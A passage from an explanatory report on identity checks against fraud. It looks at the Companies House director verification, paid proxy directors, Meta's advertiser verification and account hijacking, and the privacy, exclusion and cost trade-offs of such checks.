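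These numbers are invented, and the published counts don't include the real pass rate for British directors. Companies House's progress report covers codes issued, agents suspended and complaints received, but it doesn't estimate how many false identities the system accepted. Because impostors who pass look like everyone else, testers would have to send known fakes through both the online service and a sample of agents to measure p.

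Relying on employees to spot fakes by eye is risky, since people in the tests described earlier did barely better than guessing with recent AI-generated images. Trained staff who compare a face with a document should do better, but those tests don't show by how much.

Stolen identities were a problem long before AI. By March 2026, Companies House had redacted 77,900 incorporation documents to remove personal data used without consent. A working identity check should make this much rarer for new directors, because a name and date of birth are no longer enough. The check doesn't stop someone from registering a company at a stranger's address, and Companies House had removed 151,000 registered office addresses by the same date.

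### Paid stand-ins, foreign companies and hacked accounts

A stand-in can defeat even a perfect identity check by using their own passport. Barrow told The Times that he was seeing more "paid-for proxy directors", who in effect sell their identities to hide the real operators. Payments in the Atherton phoenix scheme suggested a price between £670 and £22,000 per company. At £50 an hour, a front would earn back the lower price in about 13 hours and the higher one in 18 days. Corvane's first front lasted five weeks, which was long enough to cover either price.

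Linking is the best answer to this. A rule that triggered a review at a person's twentieth directorship would have caught Neville Taylor, the Atherton stand-in with more than 400 companies, much earlier. Groups would then have to recruit more stand-ins and use each one less, which costs more but is still possible. Banks check identity too, and fraudsters still find money mules, people willing to lend an account.

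Meta's data suggest that a large share of bad advertisers can pass a check or borrow an identity. In one analysis, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted verification details. If that refers to total volume, verified advertisers still produced a third of it. The analysis covers banned goods as well as scams, so a third is not a failure rate for fraud, but it is still a reason not to treat a verified badge as proof of honesty.

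Corvane could avoid the British check by registering abroad, or by quoting a real company's number without registering anything. The check also still doesn't cover some British structures. Spotlight on Corruption lists limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and the officers of corporate owners, and notes that the government had given no timetable for including them. Fraudsters who find ordinary companies harder to use may move to whichever of these is easiest.

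Fraudsters can also get around identity checks by taking over a real person's account. A hacker locked a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force out of her Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. A former colleague, Mike Lavery, invested C$40,000 (about US$28,000) because he thought he was talking to a trusted friend. At least four other military colleagues lost money. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down.

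This scam used ordinary posts and messages, so advertiser verification would not have applied. Even if Meta had checked the recruiter's passport, the check would have made the account more convincing. Platforms need to repeat the check when an account suddenly changes its device, payment card or type of advert, and to respond quickly when the real owner complains.

Checks can also weaken when the people enforcing them stop. Meta found that about 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Meta says the team was always temporary. The campaign used several kinds of enforcement, so the results don't isolate the effect of identity checks, but they show how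 quickly replacements can arrive through new intermediaries.

### Privacy, exclusion and cost

Identity checks require many honest people to hand over sensitive documents to stop a much smaller number of fraudsters. Anyone who steals those documents can impersonate their owners, so a badly protected database could help fraudsters open new fronts. Companies can reduce this risk by recording that a person passed and deleting the document images. In Britain, directors have a personal code that lets them prove they passed without sending their passport to every company they join.

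Stalkers and fraudsters can read a public register as easily as customers can. Since 2025, people have been able to apply to hide the day of their birth, their signature, their occupation and, in most cases, their home address. This protects honest directors but leaves outside investigators with fewer details for linking companies to each other, so Companies House has to do more of that work itself.

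Anonymity matters most for domain names. Someone running a website about an abusive employer or a repressive government may have good reason to keep their name from the registrar as well as the public, since a court could order the registrar to reveal it or a hacker could steal it. There is a stronger reason to ask who runs a company, because companies get limited liability and can take on debts. One compromise would be to check only people who buy domains in bulk. This would spare most individuals, but how much abuse it caught would depend heavily on how the rule defined a bulk purchase.

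Some people can't easily pass an online check because they lack a suitable document, a smartphone or the confidence to use one. Companies House works with charities and has case officers who give one-to-one help. It reports about one complaint for every 5,000 people verified, and in its February 2026 survey, 90% of those who had completed the check found it easy. The survey result leaves out anyone who gave up, and those people may not complain either. If even 1% of the 6–7 million people who need to verify couldn't do so, 60,000–70,000 honest people could lose the right to run their own companies. Agents are the main alternative for them, which is a reason to supervise agents well rather than abolish them.

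Verification through the government's service is free, but if it takes 20 minutes per person, 6.5 million people will spend about 2.2 million hours on it. Companies House cites an estimate that a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210–400 million a year. That estimate covers the value of greater transparency to people who rely on the register to make decisions, so it shouldn't be counted as fraud prevented.

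Meta held back from verifying every advertiser partly because of the cost. It estimated that doing so would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion on its 2024 sales. One supplier had quoted at least $20 per advertiser, but Meta says it turned the supplier down because the verification process took too long. A small shop could absorb $20 more easily than repeated delays or a wrongful rejection.

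The lost revenue is a cost to Meta, but only part of it is a cost to anyone else. According to Meta's documents, it earns about $7 billion a year from the adverts most likely to be scams, and victims gain if that money disappears. A regulator would need to know how much of the $7.9 billion loss would come from honest advertisers who failed the check or didn't bother with it, but the documents don't show this.
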